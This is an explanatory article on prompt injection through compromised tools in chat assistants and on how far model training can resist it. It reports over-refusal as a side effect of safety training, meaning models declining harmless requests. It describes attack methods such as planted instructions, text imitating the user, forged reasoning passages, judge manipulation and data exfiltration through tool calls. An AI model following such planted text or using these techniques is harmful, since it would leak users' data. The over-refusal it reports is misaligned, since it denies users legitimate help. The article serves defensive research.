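# Can a chat assistant's own training contain a compromised tool?

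## What a compromised tool can do, and what containing it would mean

A chat assistant is software built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model on its own can only write, so to look up an order, search the web or send an email it needs tools, which are other programs that it can call and whose output it then reads. The host application is the software that runs the model, calls the tools and passes their output back. The model's context is the text it has before it at any moment, and a tool response is the output from a tool that the host application places in that context.

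Much of the text that tools return, such as web pages, emails, product reviews and shared files, comes from people whom neither the user nor the assistant's maker knows, and some of them are hostile. A tool response is compromised when an attacker controls part or all of it. Developers train their models to distrust such text and to refuse harmful requests. This trained behaviour is model-level alignment, as distinct from the filters, permissions and other software around the model. How much of the damage from a compromised tool it can hold back by itself depends a good deal on what "compromised" and "hold back" mean.

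An online shop's assistant might have two tools, one that looks up orders and one that sends email. If an attacker corrupts the order lookup, the email tool adds to the problem because it still works exactly as its makers intended.

### One tool call, step by step

A customer writes that her parcel is late and asks where it is. The context already holds the shop's instructions to the model and a description of each tool. The model writes a short structured message that names the order-lookup tool and gives the order number. This message is only text, so nothing has happened outside the conversation yet. The host application then reads the message, runs the lookup, appends the result as a new message and runs the model again on the longer context. The model may now answer the customer, or it may write another call, perhaps to the email tool, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025),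 which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the same cycle and says it continues until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

Every message carries a role, a label for its source. OpenAI uses five: system for OpenAI's own messages, developer for the business that builds the application, user for the customer, assistant for what the model wrote earlier, and tool for what a program returned. Researchers often group the first two as "system", and models that reason before answering also produce private reasoning text. The host application sets the role, so an attacker who writes a tool's response can change its text but not its label. Whether the model relies on the label or on how the text looks has to be tested.

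The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to models, which developers used to do by hand for each tool and model. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describe its three parts: a host, which is the application the customer sees; a client inside it, which handles the protocol messages; and a server, which offers the tools. In an example from the MCP specification (2026), a request names a weather tool and gives New York as the location, and the reply contains a line of text with the temperature and sky conditions, plus an error flag. The protocol sets the format of the reply but does not restrict what the text says. A server may also declare a schema, a formal list of the fields its results contain, but the MCP documentation makes this optional, and a schema that requires a delivery note to be text does not limit what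 somebody writes in it.

Data and instructions thus reach the model through one channel, in the same form. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the attack this makes possible and named it indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants an instruction in content that the model reads while working for someone else. The researchers built a mock chat application with search, email, an address book and a memory, and they also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Planted text steered both. In the mock application, it made the model forward the attacker's message to people in the address book. On Bing Chat, planted prompts worked even though the same kind of prompt ended the session when a user typed it. These demonstrations, many of them on prepared content, show that the attack was possible in 2023, but not how often it would succeed.

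### How much the attacker controls

The easiest position for an attacker to reach is control of a fragment of what the tool returns. Somebody outside the shop fills in a gift message or a seller's note, and the lookup returns it along with the genuine order. Errico and colleagues describe a support ticket, written like a customer's bug report, that asks for company logs to be sent to an outside address. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* cites two similar demonstrations, a shared Google Drive file that manipulated a connected chatbot and a calendar invitation that led to the disclosure of emails. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything and needs only one field that they can write in and that an assistant will later read. However, they must write the text in advance, without knowing what the customer will ask, and the honest text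 around it may contradict it.

An attacker who can write to the shop's order database, or who owns a web page that a browsing tool fetches, controls the tool's whole response. No untampered text remains to reveal the corruption, and the order date, payment status and delivery note can all support the same false story. The attacker still cannot see the conversation.

That last limit also weakens when an attacker controls the whole server. The server receives each query, so it can return clean results to a tester and corrupt ones to a chosen customer, and it can change its replies from one call to the next. It also supplies the tool's name and description, which the model reads before it calls anything. According to Errico and colleagues, an attacker can gain this control by publishing a server that looks official or by altering one that people already trust. They report that the public MCP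 registry required only proof that the publisher owned a code repository or a domain, and that it did not review code or scan for malware.

Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, a server should receive only the context it needs, and the full conversation should stay with the host. These principles limit what the host application sends on its own, but not what the model writes into a query. The security blog Embrace The Red tested this in ChatGPT's deep research feature, and *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* reports that the assistant could use data from one connected source in its queries to another. OpenAI warns developers that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context. In the shop, a lookup server that should see only an order number might send a reply that leads the model to include the customer's address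 in its next query.

When a whole server is malicious, some of its attacks bypass the model's judgement. Errico and colleagues report that an unofficial server for Postmark, an email service, secretly sent attackers a copy of every email it sent, even though the model's requests were legitimate. They also list a flaw in a widely used connector, mcp-remote, that let a malicious server run code on the machine that connected to it. Training the model would not prevent either attack. Alignment can help contain an attack only when the attacker needs the model to do something.

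### Three kinds of payload

If the attacker does need the model, the simplest payload is an instruction. The lookup returns the order, followed by an instruction for the assistant to email the customer's purchase history to an address the attacker owns.

A second technique is to imitate a more trusted role. The attacker formats part of the tool response to look like the end of the tool's message and the start of a new one from the customer, asking for her history to be sent to that address. The host application still labels the entire text "tool". The imitation succeeds only if the model mistakes the passage for a message from the customer.

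The last kind, a false-data response, contains no instruction and only misstates facts. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to send her delivery details to the seller, and the lookup gives the attacker's address as the seller's. The assistant then follows her request and emails her details to the attacker, using an email tool that works correctly. The lookup might also falsely report that her payment failed, leading the assistant to advise her in good faith to pay again.

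A false answer doesn't prove that a tool returned false data, though, because a planted instruction can also cause one. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly by planting an instruction to do so. The customer sees an untrue statement in both cases, but a model that ignores planted instructions would have resisted that attack and would still repeat false data.

### Two grounds for refusing

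A model can decline a request in a compromised tool response because it came from a tool, and tools cannot give the model orders. OpenAI's chain of command, the ranking that settles conflicts between instructions, gives tool messages "No Authority" and requires the model to treat any instruction inside them as information.

The rule needs an exception because users often want the assistant to act on what a tool returns, as when a programmer asks for a feature and expects the assistant to follow the project's guidance files. In the shop, the lookup may legitimately return a note that the address lacks a flat number and that the customer should supply it. OpenAI therefore asks the model to use judgement: to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user when an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage.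 In one of its examples, a user tells the assistant to carry out the security updates on a company wiki, where an attacker has added instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. Although the user did delegate authority to that page, OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask, more because of what the instructions would do than because of where they came from.

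The other reason to refuse is that the act is harmful no matter who asks for it. OpenAI has root-level rules that no system message, developer or user can override, including a ban on detailed steps for making chemical or biological weapons. Such a rule ought to hold against a tool response just as it does against a user, because it applies regardless of who is speaking. An attacker should therefore gain nothing by forging a role.

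Its weakness is that attacks seldom require an action that is wrong in itself. Whether emailing an order history is a normal service or a theft depends only on who asked for it, the customer or a stranger.

| What the corrupted lookup returns | Rejecting the source | Rejecting the act |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to email the purchase history to a stranger | Can catch it | Mostly misses it, since the act is ordinary |
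| An instruction to write something dangerous, such as directions for a weapon | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Either instruction, in text that imitates the customer | Misses it if the imitation works | Catches only the dangerous request |
| The attacker's address in place of the seller's, with no instruction | Finds no order to reject | Misses it, unless the resulting act looks harmful |

OpenAI, in explaining its training on conflicts between instructions, traces requests for disallowed content, attempts to extract private information and prompt injection to one root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. That diagnosis does not cover the false-data response in the bottom row. The assistant that mails the customer's details to the wrong address has followed the right instruction, hers, and has trusted the lookup tool for the information the shop installed it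 to provide. A habit of checking could help. OpenAI does ask its models to weigh how trustworthy a tool and a recipient are before they send anything sensitive, but a model can only weigh what it can see, and an invented address for a seller looks much like a real one.

### What would count as containment

Harm by way of the model takes three steps. The payload arrives in the context. The model acts on it, by writing a tool call or an answer. The host application then executes the call, or shows the answer to the customer. For a single attempt the chance of harm is a product:

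P(harm) = P(payload arrives) × P(model acts, given arrival) × P(host executes, given the model's act)

Model-level alignment reduces the middle term, the chance that the model follows the payload. Suppose, for illustration, that the corrupted lookup always delivers its payload, that the host application executes every call, and that training lowers the middle term from 20 per cent to 2. The risk per attempt falls tenfold, which is well worth having. But the remaining 2 per cent describes only the payloads that somebody tried, and the next attacker can pick a different one.

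A containment boundary is a control that limits what an attacker can achieve after a component has been compromised, whatever input the attacker chooses. For a corrupted lookup, the boundary must keep a certain outcome out of reach for every response the lookup could return. A test of the model measures only how often the attack worked on a sample of those responses.

In the shop, the host application could allow the email tool to send only to the address on the customer's account. Text from the lookup then couldn't get her purchase history emailed to a stranger, even if the model obeyed every word of it, so the final term of the product would be zero for that harm. The host application must take the permitted address from somewhere other than the compromised lookup, or the attacker could supply it. Even with this limit, the attacker could still have the assistant send the customer a misleading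 email, and she could no longer use the assistant to email the seller.

Requiring human approval makes an attack less likely to succeed, by an amount that depends on the attacker's story, but it usually doesn't contain a compromised tool. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. A customer who sees an email about to go to an unknown address in the middle of a parcel enquiry may well stop it. If the lookup result has already listed that address as the seller's, she will probably approve the email. OpenAI also notes that users who are asked to confirm many trivial actions can get into the habit of approving everything.

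Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, sort defences into six layers: the model's alignment, the host application, the client, the server, the network, and the registries that distribute servers. For each attack they name a primary layer, the earliest point where prevention is feasible, and a secondary layer, the fallback if the first fails. They call the host application the "final programmable control point" before a tool runs. They assigned the layers by reasoning about who controls what, not from measured success rates, so the scheme shows where a boundary could be placed but not how well any given model resists attack.

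The same dependence on surroundings limits what testing a model can establish about a product. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the software and tools around it, and C the setting in which people use it. They did not study attacks through tools, but the formula fits the shop well enough. The same model, with the same weakness for planted instructions, leaks a purchase history if its email tool can write to anyone, but not by that route if the tool's recipients are restricted.

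Developers generally do not claim that training amounts to a boundary. OpenAI states that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk, and that its production models do not yet fully match its specification. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, a help page for users who connect apps or web access, lists protections at the model, product and system levels, and acknowledges that the industry has not yet fully addressed prompt injection. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guidance advises plugin developers to request only the permissions they need and to assume that malicious input will reach them.

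Permissions help least when the harm is in the answer itself. When the assistant wrongly tells the customer that her payment failed, the host application only displays text. An output filter might recognise directions for a weapon, but it can't recognise a wrong payment status unless it can check a second, uncompromised record. Most of the time, the last check before the customer reads the answer is the model's judgement of the text the lookup returned.

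## How a model judges whether tool text has authority

The "tool" label on the order lookup's reply protects the customer only if it affects how the model treats the labeled text. Researchers have tested whether it does by measuring a model's internal state while it reads, and by putting the same text under different labels.

### One stream, two ways to resist

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each run, software turns the whole context into one sequence of tokens. It marks the start of each message with role tags, which are special tokens that name the role of the text that follows. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that the model has only this sequence to go on, and that the tags are its only formal mark of source. Tone, vocabulary and explicit claims about who is speaking also hint at a source, but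 an attacker can write any of these into a tool response.

Developers train models to rank the roles, a method known as the instruction hierarchy. Suppose a web page contains a hidden request to upload a file of passwords, and the assistant ignores it. The model may have registered that the request came from a tool, or it may have matched the request to attacks it met in training, where demands for password files are common. Ye and colleagues call these explanations role perception and attack memorisation, and a test that only counts refusals can't distinguish between them.

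A model can judge a request in a tool response by its source or by its resemblance to known attacks, and these methods can give different results when an attacker changes the wording. Rewording doesn't change where the request came from, so a model that tracks the source doesn't need to have seen the phrasing before. A model that relies on familiarity needs the new attack to resemble an old one, and the attacker controls how closely it does. Relying on familiarity can also block legitimate requests. If a shop's assistant treated every request to email a purchase history as suspect, it would turn away customers who wanted their own.

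When an attack succeeds, the model may have mistaken the source of the text, or it may have identified the source correctly and ignored the hierarchy. Behaviour alone can't show which happened, so Ye and colleagues looked inside the models.

### Measuring a role from inside

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the text. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers to predict a property of the token, in this case its role.

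If such a probe were trained on real conversations, it could learn the style of users' messages and ignore their tags. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 neutral passages of 1,024 tokens for each model and wrapped every passage in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They left the tag tokens out of the training data and added filler text so that a token's position would not reveal its role. The probe could then learn only from the tags' effect on the surrounding words.

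For a token t with hidden state h(t), the probe gives a probability for each role. The paper names these after the roles:

Userness(t) = P(user | h(t))

Toolness is the same quantity for the tool role, and "CoTness" (from "chain of thought") is the equivalent for the model's private reasoning. The researchers average each score over a passage to measure how strongly the model represents that passage as coming from the corresponding role.

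The researchers first tested the probe on a short chat about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent CoTness on average, while the user's and assistant's text scored 3 and 5 per cent. The probe therefore worked on real dialogue, which was not in its training data. When the researchers deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85 per cent CoTness and only 2 per cent Userness. The probe was trained only on the effect of tags but also responded to style, so tags and style have overlapping effects on the hidden state, and style had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

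For an assistant with tools, the important case is text that sounds like a user but comes from a tool. Ye and colleagues tested this case on 200 conversations with four open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B). Users' messages scored between 84 and 100 per cent Userness under the correct user tags. Under tool tags, they scored between 76 and 88 per cent, and Toolness never passed 20 per cent. The tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. If the models had gone by the tags, it would have fallen to about zero.

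### From misreading to obedience

To test whether the misreading matters, the same researchers attacked six OpenAI models from 2025: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, and GPT-5 in its nano, mini and full sizes. Each model ran as an agent with access to a command line and a folder containing a credentials file, and was asked to summarise a web page. The page contained a hidden command to upload the file. In half the trials, the researchers added a paragraph that imitated the model's private reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. They ran 100 pages in each version and counted every attempt to send the file, successful or not.

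The ordinary command succeeded 26 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every other model. Adding the forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on all of them. Both versions had the same tool label, so a general rule against taking orders from tools was not what stopped the ordinary command.

A separate experiment tested whether the forgeries succeeded because of their style or their argument. The forged reasoning sat in a user's message alongside one of 313 harmful requests, so the percentages do not measure attacks through tools. When the researchers had another model rewrite each forgery in plain prose with the same argument, average success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. On gpt-oss-20b, the original forgeries scored 79 per cent CoTness, the model's genuine reasoning 68, and the plain versions 29. The quality of the argument made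 little difference. Forgeries with an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether role confusion explains attacks more ordinary than forged reasoning. They fixed one command to upload the credentials file and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Some templates stated that the command came from the user, and others that it came from a tool. Some copied the chat formats of other models, and a few gave no hint of a role. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, they measured the Userness of the command's own tokens before the model had written anything, then grouped the attempts by that score. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the lowest group and 70 per cent in the highest. Templates that claimed to speak for the user made up 24 per cent of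 the set but all of the top 5 per cent by Userness, so a plain claim to be the user had some of the effect of a real tag. Higher Userness also went with more success among templates that declared the same role. In their regression, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness went with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

All 1,000 attempts ran on the one model of the six that ordinary injections already fooled fairly often. The account fits the larger gpt-oss-120b less well. Its Userness score for user-like text under a tool tag was 85 per cent, close to the smaller model's 88, yet it followed the ordinary command at most 2 per cent of the time. Something other than correctly identifying the source must have protected it. Ye and colleagues conclude that it had memorised attacks, which is plausible because an unfamiliar attack then succeeded. But they reached that conclusion by elimination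 and did not directly measure whether the model recognised the attacks.

### Does the misreading cause the obedience?

A linear probe shows that a hidden state contains information a simple classifier can read, but not that the model uses it. Mogford argued in a 2026 LessWrong post that a thermometer similarly predicts who is ill, but cooling the thermometer doesn't cure them. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers usually alter the hidden state without changing the text and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

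Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests and got results in the same direction. He then shifted the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction, which barely changed attack success. Shifting them along a direction built specifically from the difference between successful and refused attacks barely changed it either, so the method was too weak to test the causal claim. Replacing the entire internal representation of a forged passage with that of its plain version cut success from 75 to 25 per cent, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much.

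One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the probe directions are downstream measurements and were never meant as the cause. He argues from the design of the 1,000 attempts, in which the command stayed the same, only the template changed, and the measurement came before the output. A hidden factor that produced both the Userness and the obedience would have to follow real tags, respond to false claims about the speaker and influence compliance. He thinks anything that fits this description is role identity or a part of it. This argument is strong, but a template might raise Userness and separately make the command stand out more from the web page around it. Userness and obedience would then rise together without one causing the other. Comparing templates that declare the same role reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since those templates still differ in layout and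 punctuation.

Stronger interventions have different effects on different models. The defence in *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) shifts the hidden states of all tool text in a fixed direction while the model reads. Shifting along the role direction changed how often gpt-oss-20b followed injections but not how often Qwen3-30B did, even though Ye and colleagues had found the same dominance of style in a model of the Qwen3-30B family. Russinovich also found directions that cleanly separated attacks from harmless text, but shifting along them had no effect on behaviour. Fitting the direction to the difference between injections that a model followed and injections that it resisted worked on all five models he tested.

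Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found a similar gap within a single model. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B commands that the user wanted either carried out or summarised, with and without quotation marks. A probe could distinguish the two roles, instruction and data, even after the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role. It ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data about 92 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They then had Qwen choose between a weather tool and a calculator, and replaced the role component of its hidden state with that from a prompt that called for the other tool. The swap never changed the choice in layers 8 to 16, but changed 82 to 98 per cent of choices in layers 18 to 22. The distinction between instructions and data can therefore be read from the model well before the layers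 where altering it affects what the model does.

Role confusion thus predicts hijacking well on gpt-oss-20b and is probably part of the cause there. The evidence doesn't support the claim that it is the only mechanism behind prompt injection in every model.

### Moving text behind a tool label

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) also tests the value of the label, using judge models that grade answers written by others. The writer of an answer has a motive to insert text that sways the grade. Gros and Gleave expected that, if models trust tool text least, a developer could make the judge harder to manipulate by presenting the answer as the result of an invented tool call.

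The judge was tested on three tasks. In the first, based on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, the judge marks an answer correct or incorrect, and an attack succeeds if the judge marks text containing no solution as correct. In the MT-Bench task, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, and the attacker needs at least a 5. In Arena-Hard, the judge compares two answers, and the attacker's answer must beat a genuine one. The attacker doesn't know in advance which position its answer will occupy.

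Seven models served as judges under five layouts. One layout put everything in a single user message. Another moved the judge's instructions to the system role, and a third also moved the answer into a mock tool result. The remaining two added a warning not to trust the answer, one with the mock tool result and one without it. For each combination of judge and layout, three other models searched for attacks. An attacking model proposed a text, received its success rate on 20 questions, and revised it over seven turns. Gros and Gleave ran 18 searches per combination and tested the best text from each on 60 new questions. The search adapted to the judge, but each finished attack was a fixed text used unchanged on every question.

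The tool layout was more vulnerable than its counterpart in 29 of 60 comparisons and less vulnerable in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. Chance alone would produce one or two results in the tool layout's favour among 60 comparisons, so the single favourable result is weak evidence. The pattern was clearest on the mathematics task, where the tool layout was more vulnerable in 17 of 21 comparisons. Average attack success rates on that task, in per cent, were as follows.

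| Judge | One user message | Mock tool result | Warning, no tool | Warning and tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

All seven judges graded honest inputs almost perfectly under every layout, so the mock tool had not simply confused them. The most striking result was for GPT-5.4, where a written warning nearly eliminated the attacks when the answer was in the user's message but had no effect when it was in a tool result.

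Results on the other tasks were less clear. On MT-Bench, the scoring script read the first score in the judge's output, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to repeat a number before giving its real verdict. When Gros and Gleave reran the searches and read the last score instead, the tool layout was worse in 11 of 18 comparisons. Attacks on Arena-Hard rarely worked, except against Qwen3-8B, where the tool layout raised the success rate from 10 to 53 per cent.

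Most of the judges ran without extended reasoning. When Gros and Gleave replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, success in the tool layout fell from 97 to 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent for a single user message. Nobody had tuned those attacks to the reasoning version, so a new search might succeed more often. Gros and Gleave also cite an earlier test that put untrusted text in a dummy tool's output and reported 1 per cent success, but it covered only GPT-4o-mini and one simple attack, so the low rate may partly reflect how little effort went into the attack.

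The attacks that the searches found help to explain the reversal. They typically repeated the desired verdict, then either claimed authority over the judge or said that somebody had already verified the answer. A claim of verification is closer to false data than to an order. Gros and Gleave suggest that tools are usually a source of truth in training, since a search result or a program's output tends to be more reliable than the user's memory or the model's. A judge could therefore refuse every command from a tool and still believe its report that a check had passed. The same label has to convey that tool text has no right to give orders and that it is often the best evidence available. For the shop, this suggests that a false report of a cleared payment may be more convincing because it comes from a tool, although a judge reading a mock tool result is in a different situation from an assistant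 that has called a real tool.

### A boundary made of labels

Ordinary software checks a permission by reading the label and ignoring the text, so no wording can change the outcome. A model instead receives a role tag as a few tokens among thousands and weighs it together with words the attacker chose. Even if the host application applies every label correctly, the attacker's wording can still affect the result. Role tags are therefore not a containment boundary. They change how likely an attack is to succeed, and on the mathematics task they mostly made success more likely.

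Some evidence suggests that better training could make models give the labels more weight. When everything was in one user message, GPT-5.4 resisted the mathematics attacks better than GPT-5.4-mini and far better than Qwen3-8B, and Gros and Gleave expect the trend to continue as developers scale up training and reasoning. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that receiving all text as a single stream of tokens doesn't prevent this in principle, since even small models detect whether the user wants a command obeyed or summarised.

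Ye and colleagues argue that training on known attacks teaches a model to recognise those attacks, and also makes it treat legitimate text as suspect. A model that learns to reject anything resembling forged reasoning must also reject its own. To teach a model to judge text by its source, developers would need to show it the same words under different tags, with the tag alone deciding the right response. Some researchers change the model's design instead. Russinovich describes one such method, ASIDE, which alters the internal representation of every data token so that the token itself carries the mark of its source, rather than relying on a distant tag.

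Role probes can check whether such work has taught a model to track sources. If it has, the Userness of user-like text under a tool tag should fall towards zero, whereas a model that has only memorised more attacks would refuse more often with the score unchanged. Given what Russinovich found on Qwen3-30B, a lower score would still need confirmation from fresh attacks. Even a model that read every tool label correctly would still be exposed to false data in a tool's response.

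## How models are trained to ignore orders from tools

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that some answers to a given context become more likely and others less. To teach a model to ignore orders from tools, developers need contexts in which a tool response contains an order, and a way to mark the right answer to each. Developers can plant the orders fairly easily but have more trouble marking the right answers, because a model can often score well by refusing too much or by picking up an accidental pattern in the examples.

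### Answering as if the order were absent

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program, even a stranger's, with full privileges. The paper's hierarchy ranks system messages above the user's and puts tool output at the bottom. The OpenAI researchers built examples of instructions at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a target answer, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and the better-scoring ones become more likely.

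They call a lower-ranked instruction aligned if it serves the goals of the instructions above it, and misaligned if it opposes them or is unrelated. In the shop, a customer's request for a reply in Spanish is aligned. The lookup's instruction to email her purchase history to a stranger is misaligned, even though it contradicts nothing she or the shop has said. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

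To build aligned examples, the researchers had a model write a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained on the answer to the whole request. For misaligned examples, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

For tools, the researchers assumed that every instruction in a web page or tool result was misaligned. They started with browsing examples that already had good answers. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to insert instructions into the search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the original model. They then trained the main model to give the original answer despite the inserted instructions. In the late parcel example, the model would learn to give the same delivery date with or without the planted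 order. It would not learn from this to warn the customer that somebody had tampered with the lookup.

In every attack test, the new model was more robust than a version trained only on ordinary tasks. The largest gain, 63 per cent, was against attempts to extract the system message. Gains reached 34 per cent on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. General capabilities stayed about the same.

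The training also caused some over-refusal, where the model ignored or declined requests it should have met. It became worse at answering innocent questions about its system message and at accepting harmless requests worded like attacks. Wallace and colleagues had designed the tests for both to expose this weakness, and they did not expect the model to be noticeably worse in ordinary use.

### Scoring the model's own answers

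Reinforcement learning depends on a reliable score, and conflicts between instructions are hard to score. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training dataset from OpenAI, identifies three problems. A model may fail because the task was difficult, not because it obeyed the wrong party. If another model acts as judge, the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. A model can also earn rewards by refusing whenever it sees something that looks like a secret.

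They first define the rule they want the model to learn. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that role i's instructions allow, going down from system through developer and user to tool. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains at least one answer; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

An instruction therefore narrows the choice of answers if an acceptable one would remain, and otherwise has no effect. Read literally, the formula doesn't stop the attack on the shop, because the assistant could follow both instructions by telling the customer where her parcel is and also emailing her history to a stranger. The formula stops the attack only if the shop's or the customer's instructions implicitly forbid anything the shop or the customer wouldn't want. Wallace and colleagues covered this case by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned.

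The tasks in IH-Challenge are easy apart from the conflict between instructions. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", to answer in a fixed format or to keep a PIN secret, and an empty slot where an attacker writes a lower-ranked message. A short Python program checks whether the answer follows the higher-ranked instruction, whatever the attacker writes. In some tasks, refusing is the wrong answer. For example, the system message may give a password and state that it is not confidential, while the request for it looks suspicious.

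During training, a separate attacker model fills the slot. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, gets the result of the check, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, the program scores each answer, and training makes the passing answers more likely. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because it tests them against a model that is improving.

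Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. In the first four rows below, a higher score means better resistance to attack or less over-refusal. The remaining rows measure general usefulness.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance over 16 tests | 0.841 | 0.941 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, which includes injections in tool output | 0.88 | 0.91 |
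| Harmless requests in the style of the TensorTrust password game | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Share of chat answers that beat those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference for the response style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score on the internal test seems less decisive given the small gain on CyberSecEval 2. The internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, so it can't measure how well a new attacker would do. Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack both versions of the model and revise their attempts, using the same kinds of task as the dataset. The attackers succeeded on 36 per cent of tasks against the original model and 12 per cent against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained one. This is evidence that the trained model follows the hierarchy better, but the tasks concerned words, formats and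 secrets, and did not test whether the model would send emails on a tool's orders.

The researchers also trained a version without the tasks that penalise refusal. Its average resistance rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, so a developer who looked only at the attack results would have chosen it. But its score on harmless hierarchy tasks fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

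Guo and colleagues suggested training the attacker and the defender at the same time. *GPT-Red* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes an attacker trained by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI used this attacker to harden GPT-5.6 and reports that the model became highly robust to prompt injection. The attacker had less training on multi-turn attacks and non-text inputs, so the hardening probably covers those less well.

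### Pairing the right answer with the wrong one

A target answer shows the model what to do but not which answer the attacker wants. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this omission explains why earlier training often failed against new attacks. When a classifier has only two labels, making one more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vᴸ different answers of length L, so raising the probability of one good answer may barely lower the probability of a particular bad one.

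SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to the same context. For the late parcel, the three parts of a training example would be:

- x, the context, with the customer's question and a lookup result that contains the delivery date and an order to email her purchase history to a stranger
- y_w, the preferred answer, which gives her the delivery date
- y_l, the rejected answer, which calls the email tool and sends the history

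Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y in context x, and π_ref is the same probability under a copy of the model frozen before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. The first term inside the brackets grows as the delivery answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, and the second shrinks as the email call becomes less likely. Either change reduces the loss.

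At the start, the two copies are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the probability of the delivery answer unchanged and lowers the natural logarithm of the email call's probability by 20. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Further changes reduce the loss by less, so training concentrates on examples where the model is still more likely to give the attacker's answer. In the researchers' tests on Llama-7B, training on good answers alone lowered the average log probability of the bad answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

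The method needs no human labels. The researchers took a public dataset in which each example has an instruction, some data and an answer, then pasted the instruction from one example into the data of another. The preferred answer is the original answer to the example that received the instruction, and the rejected answer is the original answer to the example that supplied it. Most of the planted instructions are ordinary requests, and the rejected answer would have been correct if the user had made them. The model therefore has to use something about where the instruction appears, rather than whether its content is harmful, which is closer to tracking the source than to memorising attacks.

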